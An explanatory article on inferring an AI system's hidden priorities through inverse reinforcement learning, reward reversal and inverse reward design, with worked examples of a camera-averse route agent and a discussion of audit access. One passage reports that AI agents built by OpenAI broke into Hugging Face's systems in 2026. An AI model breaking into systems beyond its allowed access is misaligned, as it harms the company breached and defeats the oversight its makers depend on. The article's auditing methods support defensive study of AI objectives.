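# What inverting an AI system's objective can reveal about its priorities

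## Three ways to invert an objective

Inverting the objective of an artificial intelligence (AI) system can mean three things. An observer can infer an objective that would explain the system's choices. Someone who already has the objective can flip its sign to see what the original ranks lowest. Someone who has only the objective a designer wrote down can try to work out what the designer wanted. All three bear on whether an observer who sees only an AI system's decisions can learn what it cares about by inverting its objective.

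The objective that a system's makers state can differ from the one that its behaviour fits. A large language model, a neural network trained to produce text, contains no line of code that lists its aims, and *The Alignment Auditor* (2025), a proposal for checking such models, calls the objectives they implicitly optimise "dangerously opaque". Saying that a system cares about something is shorthand and need not imply that it has wishes. Similarly, *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020), a study of timely decision-making, examines which diseases a clinician in effect treats as most important to diagnose correctly, without assuming that the clinician consciously weighed them. A hidden priority, in this sense, is anything that affects a system's choices but is absent from its stated objective.

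### States, rewards and policies

The usual vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. At each step the world is in some *state*, the agent takes an *action*, and the world moves, perhaps partly by chance, to another state. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state; it may name one action or give a probability to each. A *reward function* R gives a number to each step or, in simpler settings, to each state, action or outcome. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, define the *discounted return* of a run as the sum of its rewards, each shrunk according to how late it comes:

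G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here Rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount rate γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now contributes 8.1 to the return. A policy is *optimal* if no other policy has a higher expected return.

Real agents, people above all, do not always take the best option, and a common way to allow for this is to suppose that they are *Boltzmann-rational*. Such an agent picks action a in state s with probability

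π(a | s) = exp(βA(s, a)) / Σ exp(βA(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the available actions a′. The quantity A(s, a), the advantage, measures how the expected return changes if the agent takes a now and acts optimally afterwards, compared with acting optimally from the start. The number β measures how reliably the agent finds the better option. Given two options that differ in value by 1, an agent with β = 1 takes the better one about 73 per cent of the time, and an agent with β = 3 about 95 per cent. As β approaches zero the choice becomes a coin toss.

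*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) defines a *planner* as a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner captures all of the agent's rationality and bias. One planner always takes the best option, for example, while another makes Boltzmann-rational choices with a given β. An observer can see the agent's policy but not the planner or reward function that produced it.

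Consider an agent that chooses driving routes. Its makers state that it maximises minutes saved, but it may in fact be maximising minutes saved minus 5 for each traffic camera it passes. Write m for the minutes that a route saves and c for the number of cameras along it. The two candidates are then:

- stated reward: m
- possible actual reward: m − 5c

The state is the trip and the available routes, and the action is the route taken. Each trip involves one decision and one reward, so discounting doesn't matter. If m − 5c is the true formula, avoiding cameras is a hidden priority with a large weight, because an agent that always takes its best option will give up any amount of time less than five minutes to avoid one camera. Someone may have added the camera term on purpose, or the agent may have learned it from drivers who disliked cameras. Either way, the agent's makers could sincerely describe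 it as a time-saver, and on many trips it would look like one.

### What goes in and what comes out

*Inverse inference* infers reward functions from choices. Its best-known methods are those of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, define as the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes two uses: teaching a machine a skill from an expert's example, and finding out which reward a natural system is optimising. Auditing an AI system resembles the second use, except that somebody has usually published a claim about what the reward is. For the route agent, the input would be a log of the routes available on each trip and the one taken, and a successful inference would recover the camera term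 as well as the minutes.

The result is seldom a single function, since many reward functions fit the same choices, and even the sign of the answer depends on what the observer assumes about the planner. In *Inverse Decision Modeling*, Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) define the forward problem as deriving an agent's behaviour from its parameters (its rewards, beliefs about the world and biases), and the inverse problem as inferring those parameters from the behaviour. They point out that an observer who assumes nothing about the planner or its parameters can infer nothing useful from behaviour alone. By their account, most work on inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming a perfectly optimal agent, which they consider too strict for anyone who wants to understand the agent and not merely copy it. They instead fix some of the parameters by assumption and infer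 the rest, so that the observer at least knows which part of the answer came from the data.

*Reversal* replaces a reward function R with its negative, −R, so that whatever scored lowest now scores highest. It requires a reward function, which is what inverse inference is meant to recover, or at least a system that computes or pursues one. For the route agent, the stated reward m becomes −m, which favours slow routes, and m − 5c becomes 5c − m, which favours slow routes with many cameras.

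*Inverse reward design* (IRD) takes a reward function and produces a probability distribution over the rewards its designer might have intended. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues introduced it in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) to deal with the gap between the *proxy reward*, which the designer wrote down, and the *intended reward*, which the designer wanted. The calculation needs the proxy, a model of the world the designer had in mind while writing it, the other proxies the designer could have written, the range of intended rewards worth considering, and a model of how an agent will act on a given proxy. It assumes the designer was competent, in the sense that the proxy probably leads to behaviour the designer would have liked in the world they had in mind. Like IRL, IRD infers a reward that nobody can see, but it does so from a reward function rather than from behaviour.

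For the route agent, IRD would start from "minutes saved" and the streets the designer had in mind, and produce a range of guesses about what the designer would want on other streets. It doesn't use the agent's actual choices, so it cannot detect a camera term that the agent picked up during training, though it can help us judge whether the designer would have objected to one. The route agent has up to three reward functions: the stated one (the proxy), the one its designer intended, and the one that fits its behaviour. Inverse inference tries to recover the reward that fits the behaviour, IRD tries to recover the intended reward, and reversal can be applied to whichever of the three someone can obtain.

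A search found no established AI method called "inversion-based analysis", and the word "inversion" has several meanings. In computer security, a model inversion attack reconstructs a user's private inputs from a model's outputs, as RAND's *Input Extraction* explains. *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) uses "explanatory inversion" for a fault in explanations that justify a model's output after the event. The geophysical meaning is closer to inverse inference. SEG Wiki's *Inversion of seismic data* describes estimating elastic parameters directly from observed data. The closest established method is inverse optimisation, which *Inverse Active Sensing* describes as finding an objective function that best explains a set of observations. IRL is the most developed of these methods, but it has rarely been used to audit language models after the fact, according to *IR³* (2026),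 which proposes using it that way.

### Reward models

Language models are a natural subject for these operations because developers often train them on a reward function that exists as a separate object. This is the *reward model*, a neural network that takes a question and an answer and returns a score. To build it, developers show people two answers to the same question and record which they prefer. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) sets out the standard way to fit a network to these choices. The method assumes that a person prefers the first answer with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores, so an answer that leads by 2 points is preferred about 88 per cent of the time. This is Boltzmann-rational choice between two options with β = 1. Training adjusts the network to minimise the sum of −log p over the recorded choices, where p is the probability the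 network gave to the answer the person chose. The developers then use the finished reward model to fine-tune the language model, a sequence that *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues) also describes. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The fine-tuned language model is a policy whose behaviour may not exactly match the reward model, which in turn may not match what the people who made the comparisons wanted.

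### Three kinds of access

How far an auditor can take these methods depends on what they are allowed to do with the system. IRD requires only the written reward and a description of the setting its author had in mind, so the auditor needs no access to the system. Inverse inference can start from a record of choices, but an auditor who has only that record can't choose which cases it covers. If avoiding a camera never lengthened any of the route agent's trips, its log contains almost no evidence of how much time the agent would give up to avoid one.

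An auditor who can query scores can choose which cases to test. With the route agent, the auditor could enter the same route twice, once with a camera and once without, and compare the scores. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model through queries* (2026) describes an audit with this kind of access. An AI system, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, examined medical prediction models, and the researchers had planted a flaw in some of them. The auditor could send any set of invented patients to a model and get back the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chance that an event happens and the chance that it does not. It could not see the model's weights (the numbers that training sets) or any files, and each call was limited to 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output.

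A reward model's score is a reward, but the probability a language model gives to an answer measures how likely the model is to write that answer. If the model is Boltzmann-rational, the difference between the log-probabilities of two options is β times the difference in their value. An auditor who relies on this relationship is making an assumption about the planner, and still does not know the scale factor β.

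The third kind of access is permission to change the system, by retraining it or by giving it new instructions. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers to get a varied population of models on which to test methods for measuring unfairness. They added a term to the training objective, with a weight that ranged from −0.8 to 0.8. A positive weight penalised any gap between the average predictions for two groups of people, and reversing the sign rewarded the gap. Giving new instructions takes less work than retraining, but the results are less certain, since an instruction to do the opposite may reverse only the stated part of an objective.

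How much access helps an audit depends on the task. Goyal and colleagues trained neural networks to act as auditors and varied what those networks could see. Some saw only a model's output, others also saw the raw scores or word probabilities behind it, and others saw the model's internal layers as well. They also varied the number of queries and the size of the auditing network. For estimating the fairness gap, queries and computing power mattered more than access. Access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off a model's response to one input as its response to another. In a test of lie detection on four language models, most of the benefit came from access to the first internal layer, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie that were absent from the auditing network's training. None of these tasks involved recovering a reward function, so the results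 give reason to ask what each kind of access adds for that purpose, but do not answer the question.

Auditors often get less access than they would like. In 2026, agents built by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers working for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions set in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved.

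## Inferring a reward function from choices

Economists were inferring preferences from purchases long before computer scientists inferred rewards from actions. The economist Paul Samuelson began developing the theory of *revealed preference* in 1938 and set it out in 1948. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another was affordable, the shopper reveals a preference for the first. Given enough purchases at different prices, an economist can work out which baskets the shopper values equally without asking the shopper. The theory assumes that shoppers are consistent, so a shopper who chose the first basket over the second will not later choose the second when the first is affordable.

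The same reasoning applies to the route agent. Suppose it has three routes to choose from and takes route A.

| Route | Minutes saved (m) | Cameras (c) | Stated reward, m | Camera-averse reward, m − 5c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 2 | −13 |

An observer who doesn't know the reward might assume that it has the form w₁m + w₂c, with two unknown weights. If the agent always takes its best option, A must score at least as high as B and at least as high as C, which gives two inequalities:

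4w₁ − w₂ ≥ 0

8w₁ − 3w₂ ≥ 0

The stated reward has weights (1, 0), which make the left-hand sides 4 and 8. The camera-averse reward has weights (1, −5), which make them 9 and 23, so both rewards pass. So do the weights (1, 2), for an agent that mildly likes cameras, and (−1, −5), for one that prefers slow routes but dislikes cameras more. The choice rules out some rewards, since an agent willing to travel three minutes longer for each camera it passed would have taken C. But A is both the fastest route and the only one without cameras, so the agent lost no time by avoiding them.

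### Ng and Russell's condition

The route agent makes one decision per trip. In most problems an action also leads to a new state with further choices, and the observer has to compare whole futures. Ng and Russell worked out the inequalities for this case in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assume that the world has a finite number N of states, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the observer knows how each action moves the agent between states. For convenience they number the actions so that the observed policy takes action a₁ everywhere. The symbols are:

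- R, a column of N numbers, the reward in each state
- Pₐ, an N-by-N table whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′
- γ, the discount rate
- I, the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere

Let V be the column of expected discounted returns from each state when the agent always takes a₁. The return from a state is the reward there plus the discounted return from wherever a₁ leads, so V = R + γPₐ₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R. The entry in row s and column s′ of the inverse matrix is the expected number of times the agent will be in s′ after starting from s, with later visits counting for less.

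Always taking a₁ is optimal if the agent could never gain by taking some other action once and then returning to a₁. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition from this fact. The agent collects the current state's reward whichever action it takes, so that reward drops out and only the next state matters. This leaves Pₐ₁V ≥ PₐV, and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

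(Pₐ₁ − Pₐ)(I − γPₐ₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every other action a

Each alternative action contributes N inequalities, one for each state where the agent might have taken it.

A world with two streets, one quiet and one with a camera, shows how little this can determine about the reward. Action a₁ always leads to the quiet street and a₂ to the one with the camera. If the agent always takes a₁, the matrices cancel, leaving only R(quiet) ≥ R(camera), whatever the discount rate. Rewards of 10 and −10 satisfy this inequality, as do 10 and 9.99. Two zeros also satisfy it, since an agent that gets no reward on either street has no reason to prefer a₂. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) state in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

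Ng and Russell therefore choose, from the remaining reward functions, the one that "maximally differentiates" the observed policy from worse ones. They measure the gap in value between a₁ and the next best action at each state, and add up the gaps to get a margin. From the margin they subtract a penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute values of the rewards, which favours simple reward functions with zeros in most states. They also limit the size of each reward, because otherwise scaling up the rewards could increase the margin indefinitely. The problem can be written as a linear programme, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Cevher, in *Theory and Methods for Reinforcement Learning*, describes the aim as a "simple, and robust" reward function.

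The penalty can determine what an auditor reports. In the three-route menu, suppose the auditor applies the same rule to the two weights and keeps each between −1 and 1. If λ is below 1, the best answer is (1, −1), which describes an agent that would give up a minute to avoid a camera. If λ is between 1 and 4, the best answer is (1, 0), which describes an agent that cares only about saving time. Above 4, both weights are zero. The agent behaved the same way in all three cases, so whether the answer includes a camera term depends entirely on the auditor's preference for simplicity. Even the −1 in the first answer is just the limit the auditor set.

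### Maximum entropy and imperfect choices

Ng and Russell's condition assumes a perfect optimiser. Suppose the route agent is offered the same three routes on 100 trips and takes A 80 times, B 18 times and C twice. A perfect optimiser would use all three only if they were exactly tied, which requires zero weight on both time and cameras. An observer who assumes perfect optimality must therefore infer zero weights, even though the agent usually took A, the fastest route.

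Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allow for imperfect choices by fitting a probability to every path. They describe a path by its *feature counts*, the totals of each relevant quantity along it, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those counts. For the route agent the average counts are 9.12 minutes saved and 0.24 cameras per trip. Their first requirement is that the fitted probabilities reproduce these averages. On a real road network a great many sets of probabilities would do so. Among them, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy, which is the most evenly spread and so adds no preference that the averages don't require. The result is

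P(path) = exp(w · f) / Z

where f is the path's feature counts, w · f is its total reward, and Z is the sum of exp(w · f) over all the paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and an extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

The fitting starts with a guess at the weights and compares the average counts it predicts with the observed averages. If the guess predicts too many cameras, the fitting lowers the camera weight, and it keeps adjusting the weights until the averages match. When each action has only one possible outcome, this process can't get stuck at a local optimum that isn't the best fit. For the 100 trips, it gives weights of about 0.20 per minute and −0.71 per camera, so the agent behaves as though avoiding one camera were worth about 3.6 minutes.

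The evidence for this apparent hidden priority depends on very few trips. An agent that cared only about saving time, and preferred A to B by the same 80 to 18, would have taken C about four times in 100, whereas this agent took it twice. The inference also assumes that the agent's mistakes become exponentially rarer as they lose more reward. If the agent instead picked a route at random on some trips, the same counts would need another explanation.

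Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on GPS data they collected from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They modelled a road network with over 300,000 segments and described each path with 22 counts covering road type, speed, lanes and turns. The model was then given only the start and end of trips that had not been used to train it. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4 per cent for a model that chose the fastest route. This suggests that the drivers weighed something besides time. However, the simpler model estimated travel times from each road's speed category, and some of the gap may come from poor estimates.

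None of the 22 counts was for cameras. If these drivers had avoided cameras, the method couldn't have detected it, and if the cameras stood mostly on fast roads, it might have shown a dislike of fast roads instead. With any method that fits weights to a list of features, a priority missing from the list either goes undetected or appears as a preference about a listed feature.

If the expert's true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features, a policy with the same average feature counts earns the same true reward, whatever the weights are. Matching feature counts can therefore work for someone who wants to copy the expert, even if the inferred weights are wrong, but it isn't enough for an auditor who is trying to learn the weights themselves.

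Economists reached the same model from different assumptions. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that a standard form of maximum-entropy IRL is equivalent to dynamic discrete choice, a family of models economists use to study decisions such as which job to accept. In the economists' version, the agent always takes its best option, but each option's payoff includes a random shock that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. In the IRL version, there are no shocks, and the agent gets a bonus for varying its actions. With suitable settings, both versions produce the same choice probabilities, so an observer can't tell them apart from a log of states and actions. The 18 trips on route B, which an auditor might treat as noise, might therefore be lapses, or B might have had some advantage on those days that nobody recorded.

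### Bayesian IRL

Both methods so far return one set of weights. The method in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) instead returns a probability for every reward function under consideration. The observer begins with a *prior*, a judgement of how plausible each reward function is before seeing any behaviour. By Bayes' theorem, the observer then multiplies each reward function's prior probability by the probability that an agent with that reward function would have made the observed choices. Rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives the *posterior*.

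Their agent is Boltzmann-rational at each decision, with β set by the observer. They also assume that it doesn't take random actions to explore and that its policy stays fixed. This planner differs slightly from the one in maximum-entropy IRL, which applies the exponential rule to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give an example in which three equally good paths lead to the same place, and two of them share a first step. The path-based model gives each path a probability of one third, while the action-based model gives 50 per cent to the path that branches off alone and 25 per cent to each of the others. An observer could therefore infer different rewards from the same log, depending on which model they use.

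The three-route menu involves only one decision, so the two models agree and the effect of the prior is easier to see. Suppose an auditor considers two possibilities, the stated reward m with a prior of 90 per cent and the camera-averse reward m − 5c with a prior of 10 per cent. The agent takes route A on all 100 trips. If the auditor sets β at 1, the probability that the agent is camera-averse rises to about 41 per cent, because a time-saver would have strayed from A about twice in 100 trips and a camera-averse agent almost never. If the auditor sets β at 3, neither agent would have strayed, and the probability stays at about 10 per cent. The only evidence for the hidden priority is the absence of mistakes, so its strength depends on how many mistakes the auditor expected.

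The auditor also uses the prior to state a preference among solutions, as Ng and Russell do with their penalty. Ramachandran and Amir suggest different priors for different problems, such as one that puts most rewards near zero, or one that favors a few valuable goals and many states of little worth. They prove that when the agent is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm is equivalent to using a prior of the first kind and reporting only the most probable reward function.

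The whole distribution is more useful to an auditor than any summary of it. Ramachandran and Amir recommend using the average reward rather than the single most probable one, because a posterior often has several peaks. They show that the best policy for the average reward minimises the expected loss, which makes the average a sensible choice for someone who wants to act well on the agent's behalf. But in the example with β = 1, the average is an aversion of about two minutes per camera, which is neither of the two possibilities the auditor considered.

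The posterior is hard to compute because the observer has to work out how an agent would behave under each candidate reward, and there are too many candidates to try them all. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm, PolicyWalk, takes a random walk through the possible rewards that spends more time among the probable ones. At each step it starts from the previous step's best policy, because a small change in the reward usually changes the best policy only slightly. Ramachandran and Amir tested the algorithm in simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states, on agents that had not quite learned the best policy or that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered rewards closer to the true ones than Ng and Russell's algorithm did.

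Real systems have many more states than that. Methods based on maximum causal entropy, a later version of Ziebart and colleagues' approach, have been easier to scale up. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contrasts them with Bayesian IRL on this point and cites versions that learn from images or control simulated robots. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes ValueWalk, a successor to PolicyWalk.

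### Rewards written as code

The methods that scale best usually represent the reward as a neural network, so an auditor has to explain one opaque system with another. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for a reward function written as a short Python program. A language model reads examples of behaviour from an expert and from a random policy, then writes candidate programs meant to score the expert's states high and the rest low. The search keeps the programs that best separate the two groups, shows the language model the examples they got wrong, and asks for improved versions. In some tests, the researchers then train a new agent on the best program and add its behaviour to the negative examples, in case the agent has found a way to score well without doing what the expert did.

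They tested GRACE on three kinds of task, without describing any of the environments to the language model. The first was BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds with instructions such as "go to the red ball". With eight expert examples per task, the programs learned to rank every expert state above every negative one. New agents trained on these rewards succeeded 92 per cent of the time on a combined version of the tasks, against 95 per cent for agents trained on the true reward. GAIL, an established method that trains a neural network to distinguish the expert from the learner, reached 31 per cent with 2,000 examples per task.

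The second was MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which the agent controls a jointed body. GRACE beat GAIL and a related method, AIRL, on three of the four bodies, at least with the better of the two language models tested. On the most complex body, a humanoid, GRACE scored about 5,900 and the other two methods each scored about 6,500, so the paper's claim that GRACE "consistently matches or outperforms" competing methods is too strong. Sapora and colleagues suspect that the language model reasoned poorly about long lists of numbers. The third kind of task was using the clock app on an Android phone, where they inferred rewards for setting a timer and for running and pausing a stopwatch.

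Separating the expert from a random policy is a weak test of whether a reward function captures what the expert wants. In a BabyAI task that requires the agent to open two doors in a given order, GRACE often proposed a reward that ignored the order. In another, which requires sorting two balls into different rooms, it sometimes proposed a reward for picking the balls up and putting them down anywhere. A random agent rarely completes even these easier versions of the tasks, so the wrong rewards fitted the examples as well as the right ones. Sapora and colleagues report that a single well-chosen negative example easily fixes such errors, but someone has to know which example to add.

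Readable code helps an auditor see where reward functions that fit the same examples might disagree. The program for setting a timer gives 100 points once the right digits are on the screen, and it includes a comment that the timer need not have started. Someone who reads that line can ask whether the people in the examples wanted a running timer, and look for a case that would settle it. If two neural networks scored the examples equally well, the auditor would have to find their disagreement by trial and error. For the route agent, a search might return one program that counts minutes and another that also subtracts five for each camera. Both would rank A first, but a reader could see that the next case to examine is a trip on which the fastest route has a camera.

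Readability doesn't make either program more likely to be the right one. The code is a language model's hypothesis about the agent, and its tidy function names and comments may make it more convincing than the evidence warrants. Some of the code may also have nothing to do with what the expert values. Sapora and colleagues sometimes ask the language model to add partial credit for progress towards the goal because this helps a new agent learn, and a reader could mistake that credit for one of the expert's priorities.

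The language model could also make a hidden priority harder to find. Sapora and colleagues credit its prior knowledge for GRACE's ability to learn from so few examples, but that knowledge presumably favours ordinary goals, such as saving time, over odd ones, such as avoiding cameras. In the Android tests, the language model could also discard any expert states it classified as unnecessary to the task. This makes sense for cleaning up clumsy demonstrations, but a detour to avoid a camera would also look unnecessary and could be discarded.

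## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

In the BabyAI tests, one well-chosen example was enough to rule out a wrong reward. But no example can rule out a wrong reward that leads to exactly the same behaviour as the right one. This is the problem of identifiability: whether the data single out one reward function or only a set of them. An observer faces it even with unlimited data and exact knowledge of how rational the agent is. Not knowing how rational the agent is adds further ambiguity, which the next section discusses.

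### Zero rewards, scales and constants

As in the two-street world, a reward of zero everywhere fits whatever the agent does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that observing the agent in more environments can never rule this reward out. An agent with zero reward might happen to behave just as a camera-averse agent would, so an algorithm that always recognised the zero reward would be wrong about some agents that do have priorities. Amin and Singh instead require an algorithm to be right about every agent whose reward varies, and let it return anything for an agent whose reward is constant.

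Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves optimal behaviour unchanged. The route agent makes the same choices whether its reward is m − 5c or 2m − 10c. Adding the same constant to every state's reward changes nothing either, if the agent acts forever. Amin and Singh prove that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same optimal policies in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They treat all such versions as one reward function and rescale it to run from 0 to 1. An auditor loses little by this, because the agent trades minutes for cameras at the same rate under m − 5c and 2m − 10c.

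Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding a constant to each one, can sometimes change behaviour. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes fewer mistakes when its rewards are doubled, so an observer who knows its rationality parameter, β, can infer the scale of the rewards. And if a trip ends on arrival, adding a positive constant to the reward for every street favours routes with more streets.

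### Potential shaping

A less obvious change moves reward from one step to another. Choose any function Φ, called a potential, that gives a number to each state, and define a new reward

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced this *potential shaping* in 1999 and showed that it preserves the optimal policies in every environment. To see why, add up the extra terms along a run that visits s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, discounting each as usual:

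(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, as does every later term. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, since discounting shrinks the last term towards zero as the run gets longer. The agent's actions don't affect where it starts, so every policy's return from that start changes by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. For runs that end, the potential must be zero in the final state.

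Shaping can make an agent appear to have a hidden priority. Suppose the route agent cares only about time, γ is 0.9, and the potential is −5 on a street with a camera and zero elsewhere. The shaped reward subtracts 4.5 when the agent turns onto the camera street and adds 5 when it leaves one step later. Discounting by one step reduces the 5 to 4.5, so the two cancel. An auditor who recovered this reward and read only the first entry would wrongly report that the agent has an aversion to cameras.

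Shaping can also hide a real aversion. If the agent's true penalty for entering a camera street is 5, a potential of about 5.6 on that street reduces the penalty for entering to zero but adds a penalty of 5.6 for leaving, so the agent still avoids the street. An auditor therefore has to compare the total rewards for whole routes, since a single entry in a recovered reward function may mean nothing by itself.

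### Features that never varied

Behaviour also reveals nothing about the weight of a feature that was the same in every option. If every route the agent was offered had exactly one camera, a camera term would lower all the scores equally, and no choice would depend on it. This problem is harder to notice when two features vary together. Suppose each extra camera on a route always comes with two fewer minutes saved, so that m = 10 − 2c. Then w₁m + w₂c equals a constant plus (w₂ − 2w₁)c, and the choices depend only on w₂ − 2w₁. An agent that scores only time saved, with weights (1, 0), would behave identically on every trip to one that scores only cameras, with weights (0, −2).

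*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for an agent that randomises as described below, the only reward changes that leave its behaviour unchanged are potential shaping and changes on states and actions it has zero probability of reaching. The proof covers continuous quantities such as speed as well as finite lists of states.

### The exact set for an agent that varies its actions

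For a perfect optimiser the set of possible rewards is large, because the agent's choices show which action is best in each state but not by how much. An agent that varies its actions reveals more. Suppose that, at each step, it collects its reward plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability over the actions. (This λ has nothing to do with the penalty in Ng and Russell's method.) Let V(s) be the best total it can expect from state s, bonuses included. Its policy is then

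π(a | s) = exp((r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s)) / λ)

where E[V(s′)] is the average of V over the states that action a might lead to. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)]

An observer with enough data knows the policy π, and is assumed to know λ, γ and where each action leads, but doesn't know the value function V. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function v, the reward λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)] makes π the agent's best policy and v its value function.

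Their proof defines g(s) as (V(s) − v(s)) / λ, where V is the true value function of an agent with this reward. The equation for V then implies that exp(g(s)) equals the average of exp(γE[g(s′)]) over the actions the policy might take. In the state where g is smallest, that average is at least exp(γ min g), so min g is at least γ min g. Since γ is below 1, min g can't be negative. By the same reasoning, max g can't be positive. So g is zero everywhere, and V equals v.

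With N states and k actions, the reward consists of Nk numbers. The policy provides only N(k − 1) independent numbers, since the probabilities in each state have to sum to 1. That leaves N numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The two-street world from the last section shows how different the rewards that explain the same behaviour can look. One action always leads to the quiet street and the other to the street with the camera. Suppose that λ = 1, γ = 0.9, and the agent heads for the quiet street 80 per cent of the time wherever it is. In the table, v is zero on the camera street and takes three different values on the quiet street.

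| v on the quiet street | Stay on quiet street | Leave quiet street for camera | Leave camera for quiet street | Stay on camera street |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1.54 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 3.39 | −4.72 | −1.61 |

In the top row, the agent loses reward for heading towards the camera. In the middle row, its action doesn't affect its immediate reward, but it loses reward for being on the camera street. In the bottom row, it gets about 3.1 more immediately for heading towards the camera, but it usually heads for the quiet street, which is worth 5 more at the next step. Under all three reward functions, the agent chooses the quiet street 80 per cent of the time. Cao and colleagues describe the difficulty as separating immediate rewards from preferences about future states.

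The economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar had already proved this result in 2002 for dynamic discrete choice, the economic counterpart of maximum-entropy IRL. Kang states the combined theorem that two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping, averaged over the states that each action might lead to. Any method that returns a single reward therefore fixes a potential, whether or not its user knows it. According to Cao and colleagues, many IRL methods implicitly treat v as constant, as in the top row of the table, which amounts to assuming that the agent is short-sighted.

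Economists usually make the choice openly, by naming one *anchor action* in each state and setting its reward to zero or another known value. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, which has a known cost. Kang shows that this is enough to determine every other reward. He calls it a normalisation because it rules out no pattern of behaviour, but the inferred rewards still depend on the anchor. If heading for the quiet street has a reward of zero, then heading for the camera street has a reward of −1.39 wherever the agent is. If staying on the current street has a reward of zero, the same behaviour implies a reward of −13.9 for turning onto the camera street and +13.9 for turning off it. An auditor who picks an anchor for convenience can get almost any figure for the strength of a priority.

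AIRL, one of the neural-network methods that GRACE was tested against, tries to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. But Kang shows that even when training succeeds perfectly, AIRL recovers only log π, which an observer could have got by counting choices. Log π can be turned into a reward without ambiguity only if the true reward depends on the state alone, the outcome of each action is certain, the states are well connected and well covered by the data, and training reaches its exact equilibrium.

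### Which data leave the least ambiguity

Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by which reward functions each fails to rule out. They call one source less ambiguous than another if it distinguishes every pair of reward functions that the other does, and more pairs besides. The comparison assumes unlimited data in a single fixed environment. This is part of their ordering, from least to most ambiguous:

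| What the observer has | What stays open |
|---|---|
| How often a noisy judge prefers one stretch of behaviour to another, for stretches of any length | Rewards for transitions that can't happen |
| The same, but only for complete runs | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and rewards for transitions the agent can't reach |
| Runs of a Boltzmann-rational or entropy-regularised agent | Any potential shaping, rewards for unreachable transitions, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
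| Runs of a perfect optimiser | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal wherever the agent goes |

A Boltzmann-rational judge, who makes more mistakes when two runs are closer in value, reveals more than a perfect judge. The error rate shows how far apart the runs are, while a perfect judge's choices show only which run is better. This works only if the mistakes follow the Boltzmann distribution exactly. Skalse and colleagues warn that other kinds of noise may not reveal distances, and that real people rarely follow this distribution.

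Developers train reward models on comparisons only between answers to the same question. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one question would change none of the predicted preferences, so an auditor can't infer much from comparing scores across questions.

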